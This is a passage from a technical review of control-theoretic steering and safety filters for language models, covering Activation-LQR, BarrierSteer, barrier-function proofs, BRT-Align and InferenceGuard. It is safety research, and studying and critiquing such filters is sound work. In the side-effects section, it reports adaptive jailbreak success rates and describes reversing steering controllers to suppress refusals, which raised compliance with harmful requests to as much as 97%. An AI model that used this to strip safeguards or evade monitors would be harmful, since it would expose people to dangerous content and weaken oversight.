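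A one-dimensional case shows why the layer's response to a deviation matters. Suppose the state deviates from its target by 1, one layer remains, and deviations and corrections have equal weight. The best gain K is then A/2. If the layer doubles deviations (A = 2), the controller applies a correction of −1 and leaves a deviation of 1. If the layer shrinks them to a tenth (A = 0.1), the correction is only −0.05, because the layer itself removes most of the deviation. BarrierSteer's equations cannot distinguish these cases.

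Computing Jacobians for every new text would be too slow, so Activation-LQR computes them once and reuses them. This works only if a layer responds similarly to different texts. Skifstad and colleagues compared the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. Alignment was about 0.8 in early and late layers, but in the middle layers it was about 0.5 even for prompts on the same subject, so the reused matrices are a rough approximation there.

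Their theorem bounds how far the steered state z_k can be from a reference path. With e_k for this deviation,

‖e_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖ · ‖e_1‖ + sum over earlier layers i of ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖ · ( ‖ε_i‖ + (L_i/2) · ‖e_i‖² ).

Φ describes how the controlled layers pass on a deviation, ε_i measures how far the reference path departs from the network's own dynamics, and L_i measures how curved the layer's response is. Errors from early layers fade if the controlled layers shrink deviations fast enough. Otherwise, the bound grows and may be too loose to be useful.

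In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the error stayed below the bound at every layer. This evidence is limited because Skifstad and colleagues estimated L_i from the largest value in their samples, and an unusual prompt could exceed that estimate. The theorem also assumes a controller that reacts to the whole deviation e_k, while the formula for u_k uses only the part along v_k. And the version of the bound for feature strength assumes that the reference path already meets the target λ · μ_k, which an average of desired texts generally doesn't. The bound therefore supports the general approach more than the controller used in the toxicity tests.

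Activation-LQR still greatly reduced toxic outputs, from 4.16% to 0.18% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.14% to 0.12% for Llama-3-8B and from 5.64% to 1.12% for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested. To isolate the layer model's contribution, Skifstad and colleagues gave a PID controller the same live measurements and targets. On Llama-3.2-1B, both controllers reduced toxicity to 0.04%. But perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose from 8.9 to 192 with PID control and only to 11.9 with Activation-LQR.

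Live PID control, the simpler controller, did better when steering was mild. On highly toxic prompts with λ = 1, Gemma-2-2B produced toxic text 4.5% of the time with PID and 12.4% of the time with Activation-LQR. At λ = 2, PID output had become incoherent, while Activation-LQR lowered the rate of toxic text to 2.4% and kept the text about as varied as before. A model of the layers seems most useful when steering is strong enough to damage the text.

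Activation-LQR also made answers more truthful on a test of common misconceptions. For Qwen-2.5-32B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55% to 85%, while its MMLU score fell from 83% to 75%. The steering vectors came from the multiple-choice version of the test, which has the same questions, so part of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

The method needs no training, but it slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second and used 2 GB of memory for the K matrices.

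### Side effects

Steering can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In tests by Tran and colleagues, removing a fixed direction from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B lowered the model's GSM8K score from 74% to 50% and raised its refusals of harmless questions from 28% to 43%. BarrierSteer avoids this only within a limited range of strengths. On Ministral-8B, raising the strength α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the mathematics score from 63% to 10% and increased refusals of harmless questions from 21% to 68%. Results at the higher setting also varied widely between training runs.

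Steering can also weaken a model's resistance to hostile prompts. Tran and colleagues used an adaptive attack, which keeps revising its prompt while the defence is running. This attack was not used in training. The table shows its success rate in percent.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector added | Fixed direction removed | SaP | BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | BarrierSteer, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
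| Gemma-2-9B | 70 | 62 | 32 | 67 | 73 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 74 | 78 | 80 | 70 | 61 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72 | 70 | 80 | 76 | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 62 | 58 | 60 | 63 | 25 | 13 |

In six cases the steered model resisted the attack less well than the unsteered one, by up to 8 percentage points. That gap may be only four prompts, since the single-run figures are all even numbers, as they would be with 50 test prompts. This is weak evidence that steering made the models more vulnerable, but SaP clearly gave almost no protection against this attack on any of them.

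BarrierSteer did much better on three models. But on Gemma-2-9B at α = 0.01, 73% of adaptive attacks succeeded, although no standard ones did. The paper says its main results use α = 0.01, but only those for Qwen2-1.5B match its own figures for that setting. The results for the other three models match its figures for α = 0.1. The adaptive attack succeeds three times as often at 0.01 as at 0.1 on Ministral-8B, and over ten times as often on Llama-2-7B.

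People can also use steering to remove a model's safeguards. Nguyen's and Skifstad's teams both reversed their controllers to suppress refusals, partly to study how fragile they are. With PID steering, five models complied with 76% to 95% of harmful requests. A version of Activation-LQR that steers at every token position raised compliance from 2% to 97% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0% to 77% for Gemma-2-9B. This requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

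The standard version of Activation-LQR, which steers only at the last token, also eliminated refusals on Gemma-2-9B, but the model complied with only 14% of the requests. Most answers neither refused nor gave the harmful information. The controller had moved the feature it measured, but most answers still lacked the behaviour the feature was supposed to represent.

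## What has been proved when a transformer's depth is treated as time?

BarrierSteer's safety theorem assumes that a hidden state moves wherever the filter pushes it. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) tried to prove safety for a more realistic system, in which the network itself moves the hidden states and the filter can push only one of them. Their paper is purely theoretical, and a follow-up from October 2026 adds a safety margin and a small simulation.

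### From layers to a flow

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to every hidden state. If the updates are small, a long stack of layers resembles a smooth motion, and a differential equation can describe it:

next state = state + τ · F(state) becomes rate of change of state = F(state) as the step τ shrinks to zero.

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) developed this description for attention, treating the hidden states as particles that influence one another's motion. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews a theorem that the particles in a simplified version gather at a single point from almost every starting position. The trained model ALBERT shows a similar tendency, with hidden states becoming more alike with depth.

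Silvestre and colleagues add the feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors, so in their model every hidden state stays on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Let y₁, …, y_k be the hidden states of a text with k tokens. As depth increases, they move according to

rate of change of y₁ = u,

rate of change of y_i = attention_i(y₁, …, y_k) + feedforward(y_i) for i = 2, …, k,

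with each velocity projected so that the point stays on the surface.

The first line changes the architecture, because the controller's input u replaces the network's own update to the first hidden state. Silvestre and colleagues compare this to prefixing, which places text before a prompt to steer the model away from toxic output. Here the prefix is a single token that moves from layer to layer.

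Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the first token receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 405B. This makes it a plausible place to intervene, but they argue that models use it largely to absorb attention that should have little effect. When they removed it from Gemma 7B, changing one word of the prompt altered the other hidden states much more than it did with the token in place. A controller that pushed the first hidden state hard might therefore disturb the whole text.

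### A barrier on the speed of approach

The next token depends on the last hidden state, y_k. Let s(y_k) be a classifier's toxicity score for the text with the predicted token added, and let θ be the highest acceptable score. Then h = θ − s(y_k), and the text is acceptable when h ≥ 0.

The input u affects h only indirectly. Moving the first hidden state changes the attention term for the last one, which changes the last state's velocity and then its position. The rate ḣ therefore doesn't contain u, so no choice of u can enforce the ordinary barrier condition. Similarly, a car's brakes affect its distance to a wall only through its speed.

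A *second-order barrier* limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. It uses the auxiliary function

h₁ = ḣ + α(h).

While h₁ is at or above 0, ḣ is at least −α(h), so h can't fall below 0. The filter therefore treats h₁ as a second barrier and requires ḣ₁ ≥ −α₁(h₁), where α₁ is a function of the same kind as α. This rate does contain u. The system must start with both h and h₁ at or above 0, which means it is safe and not approaching the boundary too fast. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) generalizes this method to inputs that act through any number of such stages.

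For the car, let h be the distance d and α(h) = 0.5 · h, so that h₁ = 0.5 · d − v. At 40 m and 20 m/s, h₁ is 0, and the rule requires braking at 0.5 × 20 = 10 m/s². A car with no limit on its braking could always comply, but one limited to 5 m/s² can't comply when h₁ = 0 and its speed is above 10 m/s. Silvestre and colleagues put no limit on u.

For the transformer, the rate has the form

ḣ₁ = (terms without u) − ∇s(y_k) · M · u,

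where the matrix M describes how a small movement of the first hidden state changes the velocity of the last. If ∇s · M is not zero, some u makes ḣ₁ as large as necessary. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The score s has continuous second derivatives. The function h₁ already contains a first derivative of s, and the filter has to differentiate h₁ again.
- **A nonzero gradient.** ∇s does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set or in the part of the region outside it. Otherwise a small movement of the last hidden state might not reduce toxicity. The gradient may vanish inside the safe set, where the proof makes α₁ steep enough that the filter need not push.
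- **Full rank.** Throughout a region containing the safe set, some movement of the first hidden state can change the last one's velocity in any direction along the surface. Together with a nonzero gradient, this keeps ∇s · M from being zero.
- **Unlimited, continuous control.** The controller can push as hard as necessary at every depth.

Under these assumptions, a safe input always exists, and if the path starts in the safe set, a controller that always uses a safe input keeps the score at or below θ. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of such a controller outside their scope.

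The guarantee also covers only one pass through the network. After the model adds a token, the next pass starts from new hidden states, and the proof does not ensure that these lie in the safe set. The classifier must accept y_k at every depth, including the first layers, where y_k may contain little information about the token the model will choose.

### Almost every weight matrix

Silvestre and colleagues argue that full rank holds for almost every choice of attention weights. They fix the positions of the hidden states and treat the determinant of M, before M is projected onto the surface, as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. It is nonzero when attention is spread evenly and the value matrices, which transform what each token contributes, are identity matrices, so it is nonzero for almost all weights.

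Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that this argument considers one state at a time. The exceptional weights can differ from state to state, and a path passes through infinitely many states. In a simpler example, the expression w − x is nonzero for any fixed x and almost every w, but for every w, setting x = w makes it zero.

The same thing happens in the transformer model whatever its weights are. If the first hidden state moves around its closed surface while all the others stay fixed, its pull on the last hidden state in any given direction must reach a maximum somewhere. At that maximum the pull's rate of change is zero, so M loses rank there.

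For the direction that lowers toxicity, the maximum is also where h₁ is largest. If any position of the first hidden state is in the safe set, the maximum is too, so no transformer can satisfy the full-rank assumption on the whole safe set. A safe input may still exist at such a point, because the system may need no correction there, but the theorem doesn't prove that one does.

The required input can also grow without limit near these points. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object on a line that must stay within one unit of the centre. With a standard second-order barrier, the input loses its influence on h₁ exactly at the centre. If the object is moving fast enough, the required force tends to infinity as it approaches the centre, the point farthest from the boundary. To fix this, the paper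 modifies the barrier so that the second-order term is active only when it is needed.

Singh and colleagues restrict their guarantee to an operating region where M has full rank and the classifier's gradient is nonzero. Applying it to a particular model would require verifying both conditions throughout that region, at every depth, and showing that the path stays inside it. For 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the region has about 400,000 dimensions. Testing sample points would not be enough without a bound on how much M can change between them.

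The test Singh and colleagues propose, checking that the determinant is nonzero, can also miss a loss of rank. Take two tokens on a circle, with evenly spread attention and an identity value matrix. If φ is the angle from the second hidden state to the first, attention moves the second state at a speed proportional to sin φ. The first state's influence on this speed is proportional to cos φ, which is zero at 90°, so rank is lost there. But the unprojected matrix is a multiple of the identity, so its determinant is nonzero at every angle. A sound test would use the projected matrix, for example by finding a positive lower bound on its smallest singular value, which measures its weakest response to a unit-length input.

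### Keeping a distance from the threshold

With the filter of Silvestre and colleagues, the toxicity score may stay arbitrarily close to θ, where a small error could push it over. Singh and colleagues therefore enforce h > ε for a chosen margin ε, and they also choose a larger clearance h_c to which the system should return. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without bound as h falls towards ε. One version is

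G(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) ).

The filter requires

rate of change of G ≤ −β · ( G(h) − G(h_c) ),

where β sets how quickly clearance recovers. Since this keeps G finite, h never reaches ε. In terms of h, the requirement becomes

ḣ ≥ w(h), with w(h) = β · ( G(h) − G(h_c) ) · h · (h − ε) / ε.

With ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of depth when h = 0.2. It may stay constant when h = 0.3, and it may fall at a rate of up to 0.28 per unit of depth when h = 0.4.

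The input reaches ḣ only through h₁, so the filter keeps h₁ at or above w(h) + α(h). This leads to a linear condition on the input, c + a · u ≥ b, where c is the part of ḣ₁ that does not depend on u, a = −∇s · M, and b is the required rate for h₁. If u₀ is the input the controller would otherwise use, the closest permitted input has the same form as BarrierSteer's solution for a single constraint:

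u = u₀ + max( 0, (b − c − a · u₀) / ‖a‖² ) · a.

Suppose u₀ = 0 and ḣ₁ falls short of the requirement by 1.2. The filter needs a push of 0.6 if a has length 2, but 60 if a has length 0.02. This is why the theorem assumes unlimited inputs and excludes points where the first hidden state loses its influence.

The theorem guarantees a *clearance floor* for any path that starts with h above ε and ḣ at or above w(h). As long as the path stays in the operating region, h never falls below its starting value or h_c, whichever is smaller. For this guarantee to apply with these settings, a path that starts at h = 0.2 must already be improving by at least 0.115 per unit of depth. Singh and colleagues do not address prompts that fail this test.

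The older filter can provide a fixed margin if its threshold is lowered. Setting θ to 0.4 instead of 0.5 guarantees a margin of 0.1 under the earlier theorem's assumptions. The new filter also restores lost clearance and comes with a bound on how large a disturbance it can tolerate.

This *disturbance budget* applies to errors in the push on the first hidden state. Let L be the largest length of a in the part of the operating region where h ≥ ε. If the error size δ is known in advance, adding L · δ to b preserves the original floor. Without this adjustment, the simplest version of the filter has a budget equal to the largest value of w between ε and h_c, divided by L. With the settings above, the budget is 0.117/L. If L were 1, an error of 0.1 would be within the budget and lower the guaranteed floor from 0.3 to about 0.23. The theorem does not cover errors that move the last hidden state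 directly.

### Two tokens on a circle

Singh and colleagues tested both filters on a transformer with two tokens, one attention head and hidden states that move on a circle. They defined toxicity as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the second hidden state and a fixed safe direction. With θ = 0.5, that state counted as toxic when it was more than 60° from the safe direction. The other settings were the same as above. They ran 150 paths without disturbances and 40 for each size of adversarial disturbance.

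| Result | Silvestre and colleagues' filter | Singh and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the smallest h on each path | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed the margin, no disturbance | – | 1.3% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the margin, disturbance 0.10 | – | 42% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
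| Average control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept paths further from the threshold, but the comparison did not include the older filter with a lower threshold, so the benefit of the barrier Lyapunov function itself is unclear. Two of the 150 undisturbed paths crossed the margin, although none should under the theorem. Singh and colleagues suggest this happened because the program updates the input at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. They have not yet tested this explanation with shorter intervals, and they say the simulation does not confirm the disturbance budget.

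The control effort was 56 times higher. At a steady speed of 24.2, the first hidden state would go around the circle nearly four times per unit of depth. Singh and colleagues expect most of the extra effort to occur at low clearance. Some may also come from points where the first token loses its influence, and from the safe direction itself, where the classifier's gradient is zero. Control effort this large would be hard to reconcile with Silvestre and colleagues' aim of leaving the original model's behaviour largely unchanged.

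### When the classifier is only approximate

Many toxicity classifiers are not smooth enough for these theorems, and some are available only as services that return a score without its gradient. Singh and colleagues propose running the filter on a smooth surrogate. If the surrogate's score never differs from the true classifier's by more than η, then

true toxicity ≤ θ − ε + η.

With a threshold of θ = 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and a surrogate error of 0.05, the filter keeps the surrogate's score at or below 0.4, so the true score is at most 0.45. If the error were 0.15, the true score could be as high as 0.55, above the threshold. The error bound must hold for every possible hidden state, so a low average error on test texts isn't enough.

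A continuous surrogate may be unable to keep its error small if the classifier scores the single most probable next token. That token changes abruptly as the last hidden state moves. If the change raises the score from 0.1 to 0.7, any continuous surrogate must be wrong by at least 0.3 somewhere near the change. The average score over all possible next tokens changes smoothly, but limiting it is a weaker guarantee, because an average of 0.45 could mean a 45% chance of drawing a token with a score of 1.

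### From the flow back to layers

Singh and colleagues describe their guarantees as statements about the model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". They list what the model leaves out:

- **Discrete layers.** The theorem lets the controller act at every instant, while a filter in a real transformer can act only between layers.
- **Sampling.** The program may draw a different token from the one the classifier scored.
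- **Finite precision.** Computers round the numbers in every hidden state, including the last one, where the disturbance budget doesn't apply.
- **Causal masking.** In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Silvestre and colleagues say their own results hold with or without this restriction.

The gap between discrete layers and a continuous flow may be the hardest to close. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) bounds the difference between the two under regularity assumptions. Such a bound is useful when each layer takes a small step, but a designer can't shorten the steps of a finished transformer. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured these steps in the language model Pythia-410m (*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, 2026). The first and last layers turned hidden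 states by nearly 90°, and a typical middle layer by roughly 26°.

Successive updates also pointed in only weakly related directions, whereas on a smooth path they would be nearly parallel. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers probably make similar, partly independent corrections whose errors average out, though they cannot rule out other explanations. This is evidence against treating an ordinary language model's depth as smooth time.

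Engineers could instead build models that fit the theory better. In *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treated each update in two pretrained Qwen3 models as one coarse step in solving a differential equation and replaced it with a more accurate numerical method. They trained the modified models for another 100,000 steps, then trained them for eight scientific tasks. The smaller model's average accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 10.1% for the original model trained on the same tasks. The flow inside such a model is closer to the one in the safety theorems, but Fan and colleagues did not add a safety filter. Singh and colleagues leave even a test on GPT-2, a small language model, to future work.

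## Can a filter foresee an unsafe completion and prevent it?

The guarantees in the last section cover one pass through the network, which produces a single token. Harm in a text usually takes more than one token to develop, so a filter that judges only the current token or hidden state may intervene too late. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes this criticism of many guardrails for language models.

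The safety value function V, which is the smallest future margin to failure, would let a filter act before a completion becomes unsafe. Nobody can compute V exactly for a language model, but a neural network can learn to estimate it from recorded texts with known endings.

### Climbing a learned value function

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, took a first step with RE-Control. Its value function predicts the score that a reward model will give the finished answer. Since the reward model scores only complete answers, the value of an unfinished one is the average value one token later:

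V(now) = average of V(next), and V(finished answer) = reward.

Kong and colleagues sampled several answers to each training prompt, scored them, and trained a network of two or three layers to satisfy these equations on the language model's hidden states. During generation, the program takes a few small steps uphill on V,

u ← u + step size · ∇V(s + u),

where s is the hidden state and u starts at zero. It then adds u to the hidden state, and the model chooses its next token. The small step size and the limited number of steps keep the text close to what the model would have written anyway.

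On prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preferences, GPT-4 rated Vicuna-7B's answers above the dataset's preferred ones 57.6% of the time without steering and 75.6% with RE-Control. For Falcon-7B, the rate rose from 42.3% to 58.0%. With RE-Control, generation for Vicuna-7B took 51 minutes instead of 36. Collecting the training data is the most demanding part. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), RE-Control needed states and answers from 349,000 prompts for one dataset.

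RE-Control pushes every token towards a higher expected reward, whether or not anything is wrong, so it is not a safety filter in the sense used here. The expected reward can also be high even when there is a small chance of a terrible answer.

### Learning how bad a text will get

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces a filter called BRT-Align, named after the backward reachable tube. The filter predicts how unsafe an answer will be at its worst moment, rather than on average, and intervenes only when it predicts that the answer will become unsafe.

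Failure here means offensive language. Karnik and Bansal took an existing RoBERTa classifier, which other researchers had trained on tweets, and defined the margin as

ℓ = 0.5 − probability that the text so far is offensive.

A text with a probability of 0.2 has a margin of 0.3, and a text fails when the probability reaches 0.5.

The filter uses the latest token's hidden state at layer 20 as its state. This state is incomplete because the next token also depends on vectors the model has stored for earlier tokens. Two texts with the same layer-20 vector can therefore continue differently, but V has to give both the same value.

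V follows from working backwards through each recorded answer. At the last token V equals ℓ, and before that

V(now) = (1 − δ) · ℓ(now) + δ · min { ℓ(now), V(next) }.

With a discount factor of δ = 1, V would be the smallest margin still to come, but Karnik and Bansal used 0.99. If a four-token answer has margins of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3, then from the last token back to the first, V is −0.300, −0.296, −0.290 and −0.283. V is already negative at the first token, where the text is still harmless.

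Discounting also limits how early a filter can warn of a failure. If the margin stays at 0.4 and then drops to −0.1, the exact solution for δ = 0.99 is negative only for the last 22 tokens before the failure. Earlier than that, the good margin outweighs the discounted failure.

Karnik and Bansal trained two versions on prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and answers generated by the language model they wanted to protect. RL-BRT-Align uses the recursion above. Sample-BRT-Align is simpler and labels every token with the margin of the finished answer, so its labels don't reflect unsafe text partway through if the answer later recovers.

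### How good are the warnings?

The monitor raises an alarm when V is at or below 0. A program could then stop the text or call in a person. On Llama2-7b the monitors performed as follows:

| Monitor | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers left alone |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100.00% | 0.47% |
| RE-Control | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| RL-BRT-Align | 98.48% | 75.02% |
| Sample-BRT-Align | 96.01% | 83.95% |

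Only the two versions of BRT-Align distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones. SaP, the polytope method from the section on hidden states, flagged nearly everything, and RE-Control flagged nothing.

RE-Control's failure is odd because Karnik and Bansal replaced its reward with the margin ℓ for this comparison. Its exact value function would then predict the margin of the finished answer, which is also what Sample-BRT-Align learns. The difference between 0% and 96% must therefore come from training. RE-Control's training passes the final score back one token at a time, while Sample-BRT-Align's uses it directly as a label. The comparison is weak evidence about whether reachability analysis helps. The two versions of BRT-Align are a better test, and their results differ much less.

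The test also counts an answer as unsafe only if its final score is unsafe. RL-BRT-Align learns to flag answers that are offensive at any point, so some of its apparent false alarms may be answers that were offensive partway through but had a safe final score.

False alarms matter a great deal when most answers are harmless. Llama2-7b gave offensive answers to 14.09% of the BeaverTails test prompts. If the rates in the table apply to these prompts, RL-BRT-Align would catch 139 of the 141 offensive answers per thousand prompts and raise about 215 false alarms. Sample-BRT-Align would catch 135 and raise 138 false alarms. The paper's summary scores for two other datasets, RealToxicity and UltraSafety, come from test sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use.

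Karnik and Bansal report that RL-BRT-Align anticipates harmful completions "7–10 tokens in advance" on average, but the table they cite gives the position of the first flagged token, counted from the start of the answer. Across the five models, the average position ranges from 7.4 to 12.3 with RL-BRT-Align and from 10.1 to 28.9 with Sample-BRT-Align. An alarm at token 8 gives eight tokens of warning if the harmful text starts at token 16, but none if it starts at token 8. The paper does include examples of foresight, such as an anecdote about a footballer in which the alarm came before a stranger insulted him, but the monitor's average warning remains unknown.

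### The sampled nudge

Stopping the text is a crude fallback, so BRT-Align can also steer it. If V(z) is above a chosen threshold, BRT-Align leaves the hidden state z unchanged. Otherwise, it draws random vectors ε no longer than a fixed radius R and adds to z the one that gives the highest V(z + ε). This requires no gradients, which makes it fast. On Qwen2-1.5B, BRT-Align took an average of 0.8 seconds per answer, compared with 1.6 for SaP and 3.0 for RE-Control.

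The rule selects the nudge with the highest V, regardless of length, rather than the shortest one that would work, although Karnik and Bansal describe this as a minimal change. The nudges are also large. For Qwen2-1.5B, R was 100, while the longest hidden state measured at that layer had a length of 80. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, R was 4,000 and the longest hidden state had a length of 14,144.

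If the program samples evenly from the ball of radius R, almost every nudge is nearly R long, because in more than a thousand dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. A random nudge is also nearly at right angles to any given direction, so typically only about 3% of its length points along the direction that raises V fastest. The rest moves the hidden state at right angles to that direction. This may be why BRT-Align needs such a large radius and why it makes the text less coherent.

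The next table covers only prompts that the unsteered model answered offensively. The first four columns of numbers give the share of answers that were inoffensive after steering, and the last two give coherence, measured as the similarity between the prompt and the answer. All figures are averages over three datasets and five training runs.

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | Sample-BRT-Align | RL-BRT-Align | Coherence, RE-Control | Coherence, RL-BRT-Align |
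|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.117 | 0.334 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.564 | 0.466 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.190 | 0.484 | 0.706 | 0.731 | 0.602 | 0.523 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.216 | 0.380 | 0.665 | 0.694 | 0.558 | 0.416 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.299 | 0.169 | 0.286 | 0.540 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.403 | 0.404 | 0.610 | 0.674 | 0.528 | 0.487 |

With the recursion, BRT-Align turned between 54% and 85% of offensive answers into inoffensive ones, clearly more than the two older methods. The recursion made a large difference only on Falcon-7B. On the other models, the versions with and without it were within about 0.06 of each other, and on Ministral-8B the results varied too much between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.171) for the difference to be meaningful.

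As with BarrierSteer, the classifier that defined the training labels also graded the answers, and nonsense can pass it. In one case, Llama2-7b was about to continue a sentence with a description of sexual violence, but instead asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The classifier also detects only offensive language, and Karnik and Bansal list misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks among the harms they have not yet covered. They chose the radius and the threshold on the BeaverTails test set, so the results on that dataset are probably slightly inflated.

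The gains are smaller across all prompts, including harmless ones. The share of inoffensive answers rose from 92.0% to 96.8% for Qwen2-1.5B and from 90.1% to 95.9% for Llama2-7b, but only from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b result is hard to reconcile with the table. Without steering, 19 of its 1,000 answers were offensive. If steering had repaired 67% of those and left the other answers alone, about 6 offensive answers would remain, but a 98.3% share implies 17. Most likely, steering made about ten harmless answers offensive. Part of the gap could also come from a difference in averaging, since the figures for all prompts are from a single training run.

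### A forecast in place of a tube

A state belongs to the backward reachable tube only if *no* available action can prevent failure. The standard recursion therefore takes the maximum of V over all actions at every step, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) does for robots. Karnik and Bansal define the tube correctly, but BRT-Align's recursion omits this maximum, so it computes V for an unsteered model.

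For a car, this is like asking whether the driver will crash if nobody intervenes. If a driver who never brakes is 100 m from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, this version of V is negative, even though the car needs only 40 m to stop. Karnik and Bansal write that a harmful completion is "inevitable" once V reaches 0, but if that were so, their own steering could never work.

The unsteered V is a useful forecast, and it is the right quantity for a filter that only stops the text. A filter that steers also needs an estimate of whether steering will still succeed, which this V doesn't provide. Without it, the filter may intervene long before it has to, or so late that no nudge within the radius helps.

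A weaker guarantee would still be possible if V were exact everywhere, including at hidden states that the program has shifted. A single nudge to a state with V above 0 would then be enough, because the model would finish the answer safely from there without further nudges. But the network that estimates V is trained only on unshifted hidden states. By choosing the nudge with the highest estimate, the program also tends to choose one where the network overestimates V.

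Karnik and Bansal also assume greedy decoding, but chatbots usually sample. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that never gave harmful answers to harmful requests under greedy decoding, and found that they still assigned harmful continuations an average probability of 0.004 to 0.211. A value function computed under greedy decoding would miss all of these continuations.

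### Filtering on the probability of a safe ending

When the model samples its tokens, the natural value function is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues without a filter. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) removes every next token that would take this probability below a chosen threshold, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. CBF-LLM masks tokens in the same way, but it scores the tone of the current text instead of predicting whether the finished answer will be safe.

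If V were exact, every finished answer would be safe, provided the text started at or above the threshold. The V of a text is the average of V over its possible next tokens, so at least one of those tokens has a V at least as high as the average. The filter therefore always has a token it can allow. A finished answer has a V of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and the filter rules out 0.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on needless interventions. If the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely with probability p, and the threshold is c, then the chance that the filter would interfere with an answer that was going to be safe is at most

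c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

If the forecasts are correct, a safe answer rarely looks dangerous along the way. When the initial probability of safety is p = 0.9, the forecast probability of safety falls to 0.5 or below in at most 11% of safe answers, and to 0.2 or below in at most 2.8%.

Both guarantees can fail when a trained network estimates V. Einbinder and colleagues restore the second by choosing the threshold on a separate set of safe answers so that needless interventions stay below a rate the user picks. The first can still fail, because an unsafe answer that the network rates as safe at every token passes the filter.

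### A running safety budget

Some harm accumulates, so a text with one mildly unpleasant phrase may be acceptable while a text with ten is not. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which limits the total harm in each answer. It treats generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices in which the controller minimises one cost while keeping another below a limit. Here each choice is a token. The limited cost is the safety cost, which comes from a model that rates harmfulness token by token. The minimised cost is the task cost, which measures how unhelpful the finished answer is.

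Whether a further token is acceptable depends on how much of the budget the text has already used. Ji and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state, for the same reason that a car's state must include its speed. After each token,

new budget = (old budget − cost of the token) / δ.

Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor δ adjusts for later costs counting less. Suppose the budget is 1 and δ = 0.9. A token with cost 0.3 leaves (1 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.778. A second token with cost 0.5 leaves (0.778 − 0.5)/0.9 = 0.309. A third with cost 0.4 would take the budget below 0, so the filter forbids it.

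The remaining budget acts as a barrier function that the filter must keep above 0. However, discounting makes the budget grow when the model writes tokens that use none of it. Five such tokens raise the budget from 0.309 to 0.523, which makes the forbidden token acceptable. The experiments used a discount factor δ of 0.999 and a starting budget of 10, so 128 such tokens would raise the budget only to about 11.4.

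Ji and colleagues also assume that costs are never negative, so a text can't regain any of its allowance for harm once it has been used. But the average costs they report for several models and methods are negative, including −2.89 for one model without any filter. Unless their program sets negative costs to zero before subtracting them from the allowance, a long, pleasant introduction would increase the amount of harm allowed later in the text.

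### What "almost surely safe" assumes

Ji and colleagues turn the limit into something a search can optimise by making the task cost infinite whenever the budget has run out. Their main theorem is that if an optimal policy for this modified problem exists and has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. This follows because the expected cost would be infinite if answers that exceed the budget had any positive probability.

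The theorem depends on several premises:

- **An affordable policy exists.** This is a mild assumption for text, since a model can nearly always end its answer or refuse.
- **The program uses the optimal policy.** The theorem does not cover a policy that is only nearly optimal. Even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget makes the expected cost infinite.
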